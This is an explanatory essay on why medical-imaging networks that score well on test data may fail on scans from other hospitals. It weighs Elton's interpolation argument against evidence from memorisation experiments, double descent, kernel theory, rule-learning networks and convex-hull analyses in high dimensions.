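# Why a model that is accurate on medical images may still extrapolate unpredictably outside its training distribution

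## The argument and the terms it needs

Deep neural networks are computer models with very many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets by repeatedly correcting the model's errors on examples. In medicine, they outline organs on scans, flag suspected tumours and grade disease in photographs of the retina. A network can be right on nearly all the images its developers held back for testing, then fail at a hospital with a different scanner or different kinds of patients. One influential explanation is that deep networks interpolate between their training examples and never learn general rules like those a doctor would use.

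*Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), by the imaging researcher Daniel Elton, made that case with an example from his own work, software that finds the first lumbar vertebra (L1) in a CT scan. A radiologist follows the spine down to the last vertebra with ribs, T12, and takes the next one as L1. Elton found his networks "brittle" and inferred that they probably did something else, perhaps picking out the bright object just above the kidneys. This was a guess, since the study behind the example reports no test of which parts of the image the networks relied on.

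In *Accurately identifying vertebral levels in large datasets*, Elton, Sandfort and colleagues (2020) trained a 3D U-Net, a common network design that labels each small cube of a 3D scan. They tested it on 40 scans from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. With 44 hand-outlined training scans, the network found L1 in at most 70% of the test scans. It marked T12 instead in roughly 15% and L2 in 5%. The team also tried training networks to mark T12 and its rib, which radiologists use as a landmark. With 22 training scans, this raised accuracy from 40% to 73%, but the networks still sometimes mistook T12 for L1, and the team dropped the idea. Using more training data worked better. With 249 scans, outlined roughly by older software, accuracy reached 98%, or 39 of the 40 scans.

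These results fit poorly with the argument that networks can fail outside their training distribution, but they don't clearly refute it. All the test scans and most of the training scans came from one type of examination, CT colonography. Accuracy also fell from 88% with 189 training scans to 77% with 215 before it reached 98%, though some of that movement is probably chance because there were only 40 test scans.

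The rib rule also fails in some patients. Elton and colleagues cite figures of about 8% of people with stunted or missing twelfth ribs and about 1% with ribs on a thirteenth vertebra. In a patient with no twelfth ribs, the last ribs sit on T11, so the rule labels T12 as L1. Schwing, Schehr and colleagues (2026), in *CTSpinoPelvic1K*, cite a comparison on 1,242 CT scans in which rules based on ribs or counting matched the nerve anatomy in 92.6–97.2% of cases, while a rule based on the shape of the vertebrae matched it in every case. A network that ignores the ribs may therefore still be using a good cue, provided that cue also predicts the right answer in other people's scans. A landmark tied to the kidneys would do poorly because kidneys sit at different heights in different people.

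### Training, testing and scores

An imaging classifier turns an image *x* into a score for a label *y*, say a number between 0 and 1 for "pneumonia". Training starts from images that already carry labels, usually from doctors or laboratory tests. A program compares the network's scores with the labels, computes a penalty called the loss, and nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers it, over and over. It is looking for parameters θ that make the average loss over the *n* training images small:

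$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on image *i* and $\ell$ is the penalty for its distance from the true label $y_i$.

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will work on new images, because a large network can memorize the answers. Developers therefore split their labelled data into three sets. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how they use the training set to fit the parameters, the validation set to monitor progress during training, and the held-out test set only at the end, to evaluate the model.

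The split is usually random, so the test images come from the same hospitals, machines and mix of patients as the training images. Both sets are samples from one population of images and labels, called the training distribution, and the test score estimates average performance only on further images from that population. If a ward's metal tag appears in the X-ray of every sick patient and no healthy one, a network that responds to the tag alone will get a perfect test score. Castro and colleagues point to two further weaknesses. Developers who reuse a test set while they refine a model let information leak from it into training, and images in clinical use arrive without confirmed labels, so a drop in performance is hard to notice. External validation, which means testing on data from an institution that supplied none of the training data, deals with part of the problem. The 40 scans in the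 L1 study were a small test of this kind.

A test score is also an average, so rare cases barely affect it. Möller, Schoen and colleagues (2026) describe a system in *VERIDAH* that labels every vertebra correctly in 99% of CT test subjects, compared with 77% for an earlier method. They then retrained it on labels rewritten as if everyone had twelve thoracic vertebrae. The share of subjects with every vertebra labelled correctly fell only to 94%, but the share of unusual thoracic counts that the system recognised fell from 96% to 26%. If the test labels had contained the same errors, even these drops would have been hidden, because the wrong answers would have been scored as correct.

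Accuracy, the share of right answers, is one way to score a model. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a patient. The AUC, which doesn't depend on that threshold, is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC works for any two classes. For example, Schwing and colleagues separated T12 from L1 vertebrae with an AUC of 0.990, using five measurements of each vertebra and six ratios between those measurements, without relying on ribs or counting vertebrae.

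Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. Prevalence is the share of examined patients who have the disease, and it strongly affects how often a flag is right. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 10%, it flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of its flags are right. At a prevalence of 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only about 8% of its flags are right. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but a model that still gives flagged patients a 50% chance of disease is now badly calibrated.

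### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the images a model meets in use. The joint distribution of images and labels splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

P(x) is how often each kind of image appears, P(y) is how common each diagnosis is, and P(y|x) is how probable each diagnosis is for a given image. Any of the three can change.

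Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of images, P(x), that leaves P(y|x) unchanged, so each image keeps its correct answer. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes it to differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model developed on sharp images from a 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of older patients, which a clinic then uses with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. But training gives a network an estimate of P(y|x) only where there were examples. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

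Under prevalence shift, the disease frequency P(y) changes, but the distribution of images among sick and among healthy patients, P(x|y), stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) lists changes over time and between regions as typical causes. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so the correct probability of disease for a given image changes with the prevalence, as in the arithmetic above. Corrections designed for a new scanner can fail when the prevalence has changed, so it is useful to know which shift has occurred.

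The relation P(y|x) can also change on its own. Two hospitals may grade the same image differently because their guidelines differ or because one employs trainees as annotators. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift and see no clear remedy without further assumptions, other than reconciling the labels or making new ones.

Real changes seldom fit only one definition. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) classes a new disease in a pandemic as covariate shift, but P(y|x) has surely changed as well, because the same cloudy patch on a lung X-ray has a different likely cause once a new virus is circulating.

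### Three meanings of "interpolation"

Elton's argument turns on a word that has at least three meanings in this literature.

- *Exact fitting* is reproducing every training label with zero training error. Example: a network that marks L1 correctly in all 249 of its training scans.
- *Convex-hull interpolation* is predicting for an input that is a weighted average of training inputs. Example: a classifier's output on a half-and-half blend of two training X-rays.
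- *Local fitting* is predicting from nearby training examples without finding the pattern behind them all. Example: a program that gives a new scan the label of the most similar scan on file.

In a toy example, the training inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with labels 2, 4 and 6. The rule "double it" fits all three exactly, and so does a program that copies the label of the nearest training input. For the input 10, the rule gives 20 and the program gives 6. Both have zero training error, so zero training error doesn't show whether a model has a general rule or a local one. The doubling rule still works at 10, even though 10 lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs (the interval from 1 to 3).

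Elton uses "interpolation" in all three senses. He writes that networks "interpolate each training data point", which is exact fitting. He describes the result as smooth and "almost piecewise", which is closer to local fitting. He also suggests the convex hull of the training data as one possible boundary for warning that an input is beyond a model's competence. He then concludes, as a corollary of interpolation, that networks cannot extrapolate. That follows only if interpolation means local fitting, and evidence that networks fit their training data exactly does not show that they fit it locally.

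"Extrapolation" is a similarly loose term. It generally means predicting for inputs unlike the training examples, but "unlike" may mean outside the convex hull of those examples or very improbable under the training distribution. Inputs that are unlike in the second sense are called out-of-distribution. An input can be out-of-distribution and still lie inside the hull. For example, a blend of two training X-rays is inside the hull by construction but doesn't look like any real patient's X-ray.

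### The argument in four premises

Elton does not number his steps. With the senses of "interpolation" kept apart, they come to this:

1. Accurate deep networks fit their training examples exactly.
2. They do so by local fitting and not by general rules.
3. A local fit gives no guidance away from the examples.
4. Images in clinical use often lie away from the examples.

Therefore a high test score does not show how a model will behave in use.

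Elton supports the first two premises with double descent, the finding that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a network grows, and with *Direct Fit to Nature* by Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, which argues that brains and artificial networks alike fit data directly. He treats the third as a consequence of what interpolation is. He supports the fourth mostly in a paper from December of the same year, *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020), which cites a Google system for diagnosing eye disease. The system had matched human experts in the laboratory but did very poorly in field trials in Thailand, where the lighting was bad and the images were of lower resolution.

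He concludes that deep networks "cannot extrapolate", which is a much stronger claim than the conclusion above. The December paper softens the second premise to say that networks work "largely by local interpolation", and it separates generalisation within a distribution from extrapolation across distributions. But it still holds that certain forms of extrapolation will always be out of reach for deep learning.

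The strong claim needs the second and third premises to hold without exception, so a single deep network that learned a general rule and applied it correctly far from its examples would refute it. The weaker conclusion is much harder to refute. If the first premise fails because developers stop training before the fit is perfect, the network may still be fitting locally. If the second fails and a network does learn a rule, that rule may hold only at the training hospitals, like the one about the metal tag. Only the fourth premise seems hard to do without, at least in a broad form that also covers changes in disease frequency and labelling. If the images and labels in the clinic followed the training distribution, a large random test set would be a good guide to the model's accuracy there.

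The weaker conclusion follows almost directly from the broad fourth premise and the way random splits work, without any theory of what happens inside the network. If the first three premises are true, they explain why accurate models fail and give a reason to expect trouble wherever training examples are lacking. If they are false, a good test score still doesn't show how a model will perform at other hospitals, but there is no longer reason to expect failure there by default. The L1 network trained on 249 scans did well on another hospital's patients, but finding this out required testing it on scans from that hospital.

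## Fitting every training example and learning a general rule

Elton's first two premises are that accurate networks fit their training examples exactly, and that they do so by fitting locally instead of learning general rules. The evidence on the first is good, though it comes mostly from ordinary photographs. The second is harder to test, because models that work in different ways can have zero training error.

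### Networks can memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran a well-known experiment on exact fitting. They trained standard networks on 50,000 of the 60,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, using the true labels. Then they replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a cat might be labelled "ship", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. They repeated the comparison on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

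| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

A random label has no relation to its photograph, so the CIFAR-10 network could get all 50,000 right only by memorising them. On new photographs it did no better than guessing. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. When the team corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fit every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks were evidently learning the real pattern in the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

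A network with enough weights can fit every training example, whatever the labels are. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labels on *n* images of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights, and the small Inception network had 1.6 million.

This shows that networks can memorise, but not that they do so when the labels are true. The network trained on true labels got 86% of new photographs from the same collection right. The experiment doesn't show whether it did this by learning a general rule or by relying on resemblance to the training photographs, which can work because similar photographs usually have the same label.

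A network that memorises its training examples can also learn something general from them. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training networks on randomly labelled photographs sometimes helped them learn a second task on new photographs. The networks had picked up properties of the images themselves, which random labels do not change. Under other conditions, the initial training hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

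### Double descent

Statistics textbooks traditionally warn that a model with zero training error has probably fitted the noise in its data and will do badly on new data. They usually plot test error against model size as a U-shaped curve. Error falls as larger models capture more of the real pattern, then rises as they start to capture noise.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts how Belkin and colleagues extended this picture in 2019. They trained increasingly large neural networks, decision trees and combinations of models, continuing past the size at which a model can just fit every training label. Test error followed the U up to that size, then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

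A linear model is the easiest place to see why. Suppose there are *n* training examples, and the model multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting every label exactly means solving *n* equations in *d* unknowns:

$$Xw=y$$

where each row of *X* holds the features of one example, *w* holds the weights and *y* the labels. If *d* is much smaller than *n*, there is usually no exact solution, and the model has to average over the noise. When *d* equals *n* there is typically just one. The model must take it however extreme the weights, so noise in the labels can throw its predictions far off. When *d* is larger than *n* there are infinitely many exact solutions, and the training program has to pick one. Gradient descent, the standard method of nudging parameters to lower the loss, picks the one with the smallest weights if it starts from zero. As *d* grows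 there are more solutions to choose from, so smoother ones become available and test error can fall.

The effect also occurs outside deep learning, and Wilson (2025) traces it back to at least 1989 in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. Sterkenburg and colleagues also mention a criticism by Curth and colleagues, who found that for several of Belkin's methods, the error curve becomes U-shaped again if one counts effective parameters instead of raw ones. That criticism doesn't cover deep networks.

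Double descent supports the first premise insofar as it shows that a model can fit its training data exactly and still score well on test data. But the test data in these experiments come from the same distribution as the training data, so the second descent is not evidence of how well a model will perform on images from another hospital.

### Do clinical networks fit exactly?

Even on photographs, the network that fits its training data best isn't always the most accurate on new images. Zhang and colleagues also trained their ImageNet network with regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. They used random cropping and colour changes, a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Training accuracy fell from 99.53% to 92.18%, while test accuracy rose from 59.80% to 77.84%. On CIFAR-10,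 however, the most accurate network still fit every training label.

Early stopping supports the same conclusion. Many developers of medical models keep the version of the network with the highest validation score, which may come well before the network fits every training example. In one of the ImageNet runs, test accuracy peaked at 72.57% and had fallen to 67.18% by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues call this only a potential gain from early stopping, because using the test set to choose the peak overstates the benefit. They saw no such gain on CIFAR-10.

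Noisy labels are another reason to avoid an exact fit. Suppose even the best possible classifier would disagree with 10% of the labels, because the labelling doctors were sometimes careless or the images were ambiguous. A network that reproduces every training label has zero training error, but its error on new labels from the same doctors can't be below 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues use this reasoning to show that such a network's training error remains a misleading guide to its test error however much data there is. Networks can fit noisy labels exactly, as the corrupted CIFAR-10 labels showed, though regularisation sometimes prevents this. AlexNet, for example, failed to fit random labels when Zhang's team added the penalty on large weights.

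In the vertebra study, the network that did best had learned from 249 scans that older software had outlined roughly. To fit those outlines exactly, the network would have had to reproduce the software's mistakes. That would not have helped it, and it could find L1 without doing so.

The first premise is too strong as a statement about all accurate networks. Large networks can fit their training data exactly, and often do on small benchmarks, but regularisation, early stopping and noisy labels make an exact fit less likely in clinical settings. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a network can fit locally without fitting exactly.

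### The case for local fitting

Elton takes much of his second premise from *Direct-fit to nature*, by Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020). They start with a textbook example of noisy points scattered around a parabola. A straight line can't follow the curve of the points. A very flexible curve can pass through all of them but swing wildly in between, which they call "explosive overfit". A parabola with three adjustable numbers recovers the rule that produced the data.

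They add that a model can also have far more parameters than it needs and still follow the points smoothly, without representing the parabola. They call this direct fit. It uses local operations, such as averaging or looking up the nearest example, and works only in the "interpolation zone", the region of inputs that the training examples span. Inside the zone, a direct fit can predict new points as well as the true parabola does, but outside the zone it has no basis for its predictions.

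They illustrate this by training a network of about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range almost perfectly but failed from −15 to −5 and from 5 to 15. A second network learned to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second. It did well at 3 and 4, which they had left out of training, but not at 1, 2, 5 or 6.

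Hasson and colleagues don't regard this as much of a defect. They argue that if examples are dense and varied enough, nearly everything the model meets will fall inside the zone they cover, and it won't need a rule. They retrained the first network on a curve that followed the sine in the middle and wandered randomly on either side, with 30,000 training points between −15 and 15. It predicted new points accurately over the whole range, whereas a pure sine rule would have failed outside the middle. Their main practical example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It scored 95–99% on standard tests and could handle people it had never seen. They expect it would do worse on East Asian faces if trained only on Western ones.

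The improvement with more training scans in the vertebra study fits this account, since the extra scans may have widened the zone. But more examples also help a network find a rule, so the improvement doesn't favour either explanation.

The sine experiment has a similar weakness. It shows that the network failed outside its training range, but not that it was fitting locally within that range. A high-order polynomial fitted to the same points would also be badly wrong at an input of 15, even though it is a single formula in which every coefficient affects the predictions at almost every input. So a model can fail far from its examples either because it has no general rule or because it has the wrong one.

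Later work in this tradition tends to assume local fitting instead of testing it. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared networks with chicks that had seen only one object, turning through 60 degrees. The chicks recognised it from 11 new ranges of viewpoints, and networks trained on simulated views from the same chambers developed similar skills. Pandey and colleagues class all deep networks as direct-fit models because they learn by gradually adjusting random weights. On that definition, a network that finds a general rule is still a direct-fit model, so we can't tell from their result whether the networks learned a rule or fitted locally. They also tested the networks by training a simple classifier on some of the test views, so the new viewpoints were less new to the networks than to the chicks.

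### Four exact fits to a parabola

A small example shows how little zero training error reveals. Take nine training points at *x* = −2, −1.5, −1 and so on up to 2, with *y* = *x*² and no noise, and fit them in four ways:

- a quadratic formula, with its three coefficients chosen to fit the points;
- straight lines between neighbouring points, with the end lines continued outwards;
- the label of the nearest training point;
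- a Gaussian kernel fit, which puts a bell-shaped bump on each training point and adjusts the heights until the sum of the bumps passes through all nine.

The bump around a training point $x_i$ has the shape

$$K(x,x_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

where *s* sets the width, here 0.25. All four methods reproduce the nine labels exactly.

| | *x* = 1.6 | *x* = 2.5 | *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
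| True value | 2.56 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Quadratic | 2.56 | 6.25 | 16 |
| Straight lines | 2.60 | 5.75 | 11 |
| Nearest point | 2.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Gaussian kernel | 2.60 | 0.51 | about 0 |

Between −2 and 2, the straight lines are never wrong by more than 0.0625, so a test set from that range would hardly distinguish them from the true rule. The kernel fit is about as accurate as the lines at 1.6, but it has already dropped sharply at 2.5, half a unit past the last training point, because its bumps have shrunk almost to zero. The local methods also fail in different ways: the straight lines continue the last trend, the kernel fit falls back to zero, and a third method repeats the last answer.

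The quadratic is more accurate outside the examples only because the true curve keeps following the same rule there. If the curve levelled off at 4 for every *x* above 2, the nearest point would give the right answer at *x* = 4 and the quadratic would be off by 12. Hasson and colleagues also point out that a rule helps outside the examples only where it still holds. The nine points cannot show whether it does.

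### Exact fits with too many parameters

The quadratic has only three coefficients for nine points, whereas deep networks are often overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training examples. Linear models show that an overparameterised model can still fit every example exactly without treating each one separately.

Suppose the model is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and the only training example has features (2, 1) and label 5. With two weights and one example, infinitely many settings fit exactly, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the training input, so if it starts from zero, it ends at a multiple of (2, 1). The only multiple that fits is (2, 1) itself, which is also the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the *minimum-norm* solution. Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for any number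 of examples.

The trained model computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ for every input. For (20, 10), which is ten times as far from the origin as its only training example, it gives 50. The rule is global, since changing either weight changes the predictions almost everywhere, but it can still be wrong. If the true relation is 5*x*₂, the right answer for (1, −2) is −10, but the model gives 0 because its one example contained no information about that direction.

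Wilson shows that overparameterised linear models share the behaviours that people find surprising in deep networks. He gave a linear model a growing number of weakly informative features, each equal to the label plus random noise. Its test error fell, rose and fell again, much like that of an 18-layer network on small photographs. He also fitted polynomials up to the 150th power of *x*, with a penalty that grew with the power, so that training used high powers only when low ones couldn't fit the data. Such a polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve but can still fit pure noise perfectly.

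Double descent occurs in models that apply one formula to all inputs, so it is not evidence for local fitting. Elton's argument depends on the claim that it is.

Wilson goes further and argues that deep networks prefer simple solutions, which would make them more like the quadratic than the kernel fit. He supports this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\Delta\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta\,P(h)\big)}{2n}}$$

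Here *R̂*(*h*) is the training error of the model *h*, *R*(*h*) is its expected error on new data, Δ is the range of possible errors and *n* is the number of examples. *P*(*h*) is the weight that the analyst gives the model before seeing the data, and it is larger for models that compress into smaller files. The guarantee is useful for a network that fits well and compresses well, however many parameters it has. Wilson cites one calculation that a large network's error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

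Sterkenburg and colleagues are not convinced that simplicity explains much. Whether a model is simple depends on the language used to describe it, and a different coding can make a short description long. They accept that bounds of this kind can be informative, but only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language. That is an assumption about the world, and it needs explaining too. They think the argument needs a theorem where it now appeals to simplicity.

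Both sides are discussing new data from the training distribution. "Look for the metal tag" is also a simple rule, so even if Wilson is right about simplicity, a simple model may have learned a rule that is wrong for another hospital.

### Domingos's theorem

The most ambitious argument for local fitting is Domingos's (2020) proof, in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, that a model trained by gradient descent can be written as a weighted comparison of a new input with every training example.

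The idea is fairly simple. When the training program adjusts the parameters to correct the output on a training image $x_i$, the outputs for other images change too. The output for a new image *x* changes a lot if the same parameters affect both images in the same way. The gradient $\nabla_w f(x)$ lists how the output for *x* responds to each parameter, so the dot product of two gradients measures this similarity. Adding it up over the whole of training gives what Domingos calls the path kernel:

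$$K(x,x_i)=\int \nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_{w(t)}(x_i)\,dt$$

The trained model's output is then

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

where *b* is the output before training and $a_i$ reflects how strongly example *i* pulled on the output during training. Domingos concludes that deep networks in effect store their training examples and match new inputs against them. He thinks this helps to explain why performance can drop quickly away from the nearest example.

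The theorem doesn't establish that much. It assumes that the training steps are extremely small. As Domingos acknowledges, the values $a_i$ and *b* depend on the new input *x*, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. More importantly, his kernel doesn't measure distance between inputs. In his example, all the peaks of a sine wave are close together under this kernel, however far apart they are along the *x*-axis.

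Domingos's theorem holds even for a model that extrapolates perfectly, so it can't show that networks are unable to extrapolate. One such model is *f*(*x*) = *wx*², with *w* starting at zero, trained on the parabola's nine points. The gradient with respect to *w* at an input *x* is *x*², so the kernel for *x* and $x_i$ is $x^2x_i^2$ times the length of training. Every term in the kernel machine's sum contains the factor *x*², so the sum is *x*² times a constant, which training brings to 1. At *x* = 4 the kernel machine gives 16, the right answer.

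Even ordinary kernel models needn't be local. *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2022) proves that, in the high-dimensional setting it analyses, kernel and linear models trained by gradient descent are equivalent throughout training.

### Networks that found the rule

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, looked for networks that do learn a rule, using a task with a known correct method. The network has to fill in a shape from its outline. This can be done by moving along each row of pixels and counting the outline marks crossed. A pixel is inside the shape if the count is odd and outside if it is even. The method works for any shape, however complicated.

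They studied a one-dimensional version of the task, using single rows of 128 positions. They designed by hand a network that could do the counting, then trained networks of the same design from random starting weights on 10,000 rows with 10 marks each. If the layers were wide enough, training found the correct method. On 100,000 rows with 20 marks each, the error was about one in ten million. Those rows were out of distribution, since a row with 20 marks could never occur in training. They were also outside the convex hull of the training rows, because any weighted average of rows that each add up to 10 also adds up to 10.

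This refutes the strong claim that deep networks cannot extrapolate, but the success was fragile. Narrower networks never learned the method unless the team started them very close to it, and a slightly larger filter in one layer made training fail. When the team added extra layers and trained on rows with 10 marks, the error grew with the number of marks, from about 0.0001 on rows with 4 marks to 0.001 on rows with 10 and 0.01 on rows with 20.

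The two-dimensional version is closer to medical imaging. Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, the same type of network as in the vertebra study, on 10,000 outlines. They scored it by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true shapes divided by the area that either covers. The overlap was 99.8% on familiar shapes, and the U-Net also filled in some new shapes that might confuse a person. On a more complicated shape, the overlap fell to 51%. A network that had learned to count outline marks would have filled in that shape correctly too, so the U-Net had evidently learned something less general.

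Courtois and colleagues take the failures as support for Domingos's view that networks only compare new inputs with known ones, but their own successes count against it. In one experiment, they used the plain form of gradient descent that the theorem covers to train a network to decide whether the middle of a row lay between two marks. Copying the label of the nearest row wouldn't have worked, because two rows at the same distance from a third can have different labels. After training on about a thousand examples, the network was right on all 2,016 possible rows.

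In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. The network first got all its training sums right and most others wrong, and only much later in training began to get the others right too. From its weights, the team worked out the rule it had learned, which was to turn the numbers into angles and combine them using identities from school trigonometry. Training accuracy stayed perfect while the network went from memorising to following this rule. The team tested it only on new pairs of familiar numbers, so the result shows that networks can learn an algorithm but doesn't show that they extrapolate.

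### General patterns that people don't see

The second premise offers a choice between local fitting and general rules. Some experiments suggest that image networks often do something in between.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of ordinary photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an existing network misclassify each one. They then relabelled the photographs to match the network's mistakes, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled photographs did far better than chance on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

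The network must have done this by learning faint patterns that go with cats across the whole collection, though people don't see them. It can't have copied the labels of photographs that look alike, because those labels were wrong. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes to an image can reverse them. A network that uses them has learned a relation that holds well beyond its training examples, but a doctor wouldn't recognise it as a rule about the disease, and a different scanner might remove it.

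So the second premise doesn't hold for every network, because some learn the true rule and others learn real patterns that are neither local nor similar to a doctor's reasoning. The premise is more plausible as a description of what often happens. The U-Net that failed on complicated outlines is the closest example here to a medical network. It behaved much as Elton would expect, although its failure alone doesn't show that it was fitting locally.

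None of these experiments looked inside a network that reads scans. One could erase the twelfth ribs from the vertebra network's test scans, or shift the kidneys, and see whether its answer changes. This wouldn't be conclusive, because a scan with its ribs erased is unlike anything in the training data, and the network might fail for that reason alone.

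## What counts as outside the training data

Elton's third premise is that a local fit gives no guidance away from the training examples. Testing it requires a way to decide which images count as "away". Elton refers to probability when he writes that networks have "no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution", but the boundary he suggests for warnings, the convex hull, is geometric.

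### The convex hull

Suppose a program reduces every chest X-ray to two numbers, such as its average brightness and the width of the heart. Each X-ray can then be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper. If you put a pin in every training point and stretch a rubber band around all the pins, the area inside the band is the convex hull of the training set.

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, describe how to check whether a new point *z* is inside without drawing anything. It is inside if some weighted average of the training points $x_i$ equals it:

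$$z=\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

If three training films are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a new film at (1, 1) is inside the hull because it equals half of the first film plus a quarter of each of the others. A film at (3, 3) is outside because it would need weights of −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, and one of those is negative.

The formula works in any number of dimensions. A film of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels is a point in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's brightness.

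In theory, the hull seems a sensible, though imperfect, version of Hasson's "interpolation zone". Barbiero and colleagues point out that a point just outside the hull may be close to training points, while a point inside may be in a large gap between them. They still expect models to do worse outside the hull in most practical cases.

### In many dimensions, nearly everything is outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that the hull is useless as a boundary for images because new images almost never fall inside it. They start from a theorem about *N* training points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. As they state it, when *d* grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if

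$$N>\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if *N* is smaller than that. For *d* = 100, the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 10¹³ images. The theorem is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as *d* grows without limit, so the figure for 100 dimensions is only a rough guide.

That figure is also probably far too low. The original theorem is about when at least one of the sampled points falls inside the hull of the others, which takes far fewer points than it takes for a typical new point to fall inside. Similarly, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two of them share a birthday, but you would need to meet 253 people for an even chance that one shares yours.

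Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, studied the quantity that matters here, the share of the ball that the hull fills. For points drawn uniformly from the ball, this share is also the chance that a new point falls inside. It approaches $e^{-x}$ if the number of points grows as

$$N=\left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}$$

An even chance means *x* = ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives about 10⁹³ points at *d* = 100. This result is also asymptotic, but the correction only strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion.

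Real images aren't spread uniformly through a ball, but Barbiero and colleagues describe a simpler problem with medical datasets, which usually contain fewer images than each image has pixels. With only two training films on the sheet of paper, the hull is a line segment, and a third film will almost never land exactly on it. Similarly, 200,000 films in a space of a million dimensions lie in a flat slice of fewer than 200,000 dimensions. A little random noise in the pixels is enough to put the next film outside that slice, and so outside the hull.

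Balestriero and colleagues tested whether the hull works better on the features that a network computes from an image than on raw pixels. They used a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The network turns each photograph into 512 numbers before making its final decision. Using a random selection of those numbers, they counted how many of 100,000 test photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs.

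| Features used | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 trained on ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ResNet18 with random weights | 91% | 30% | 3% |

Using all 512 numbers could not have put more photographs inside the hull, because any weighted average of training points that matches a photograph in all 512 dimensions also matches it in 30 of them. Training makes the features far better for telling the classes apart, but it put no more test photographs inside the hull than a network with random weights did.

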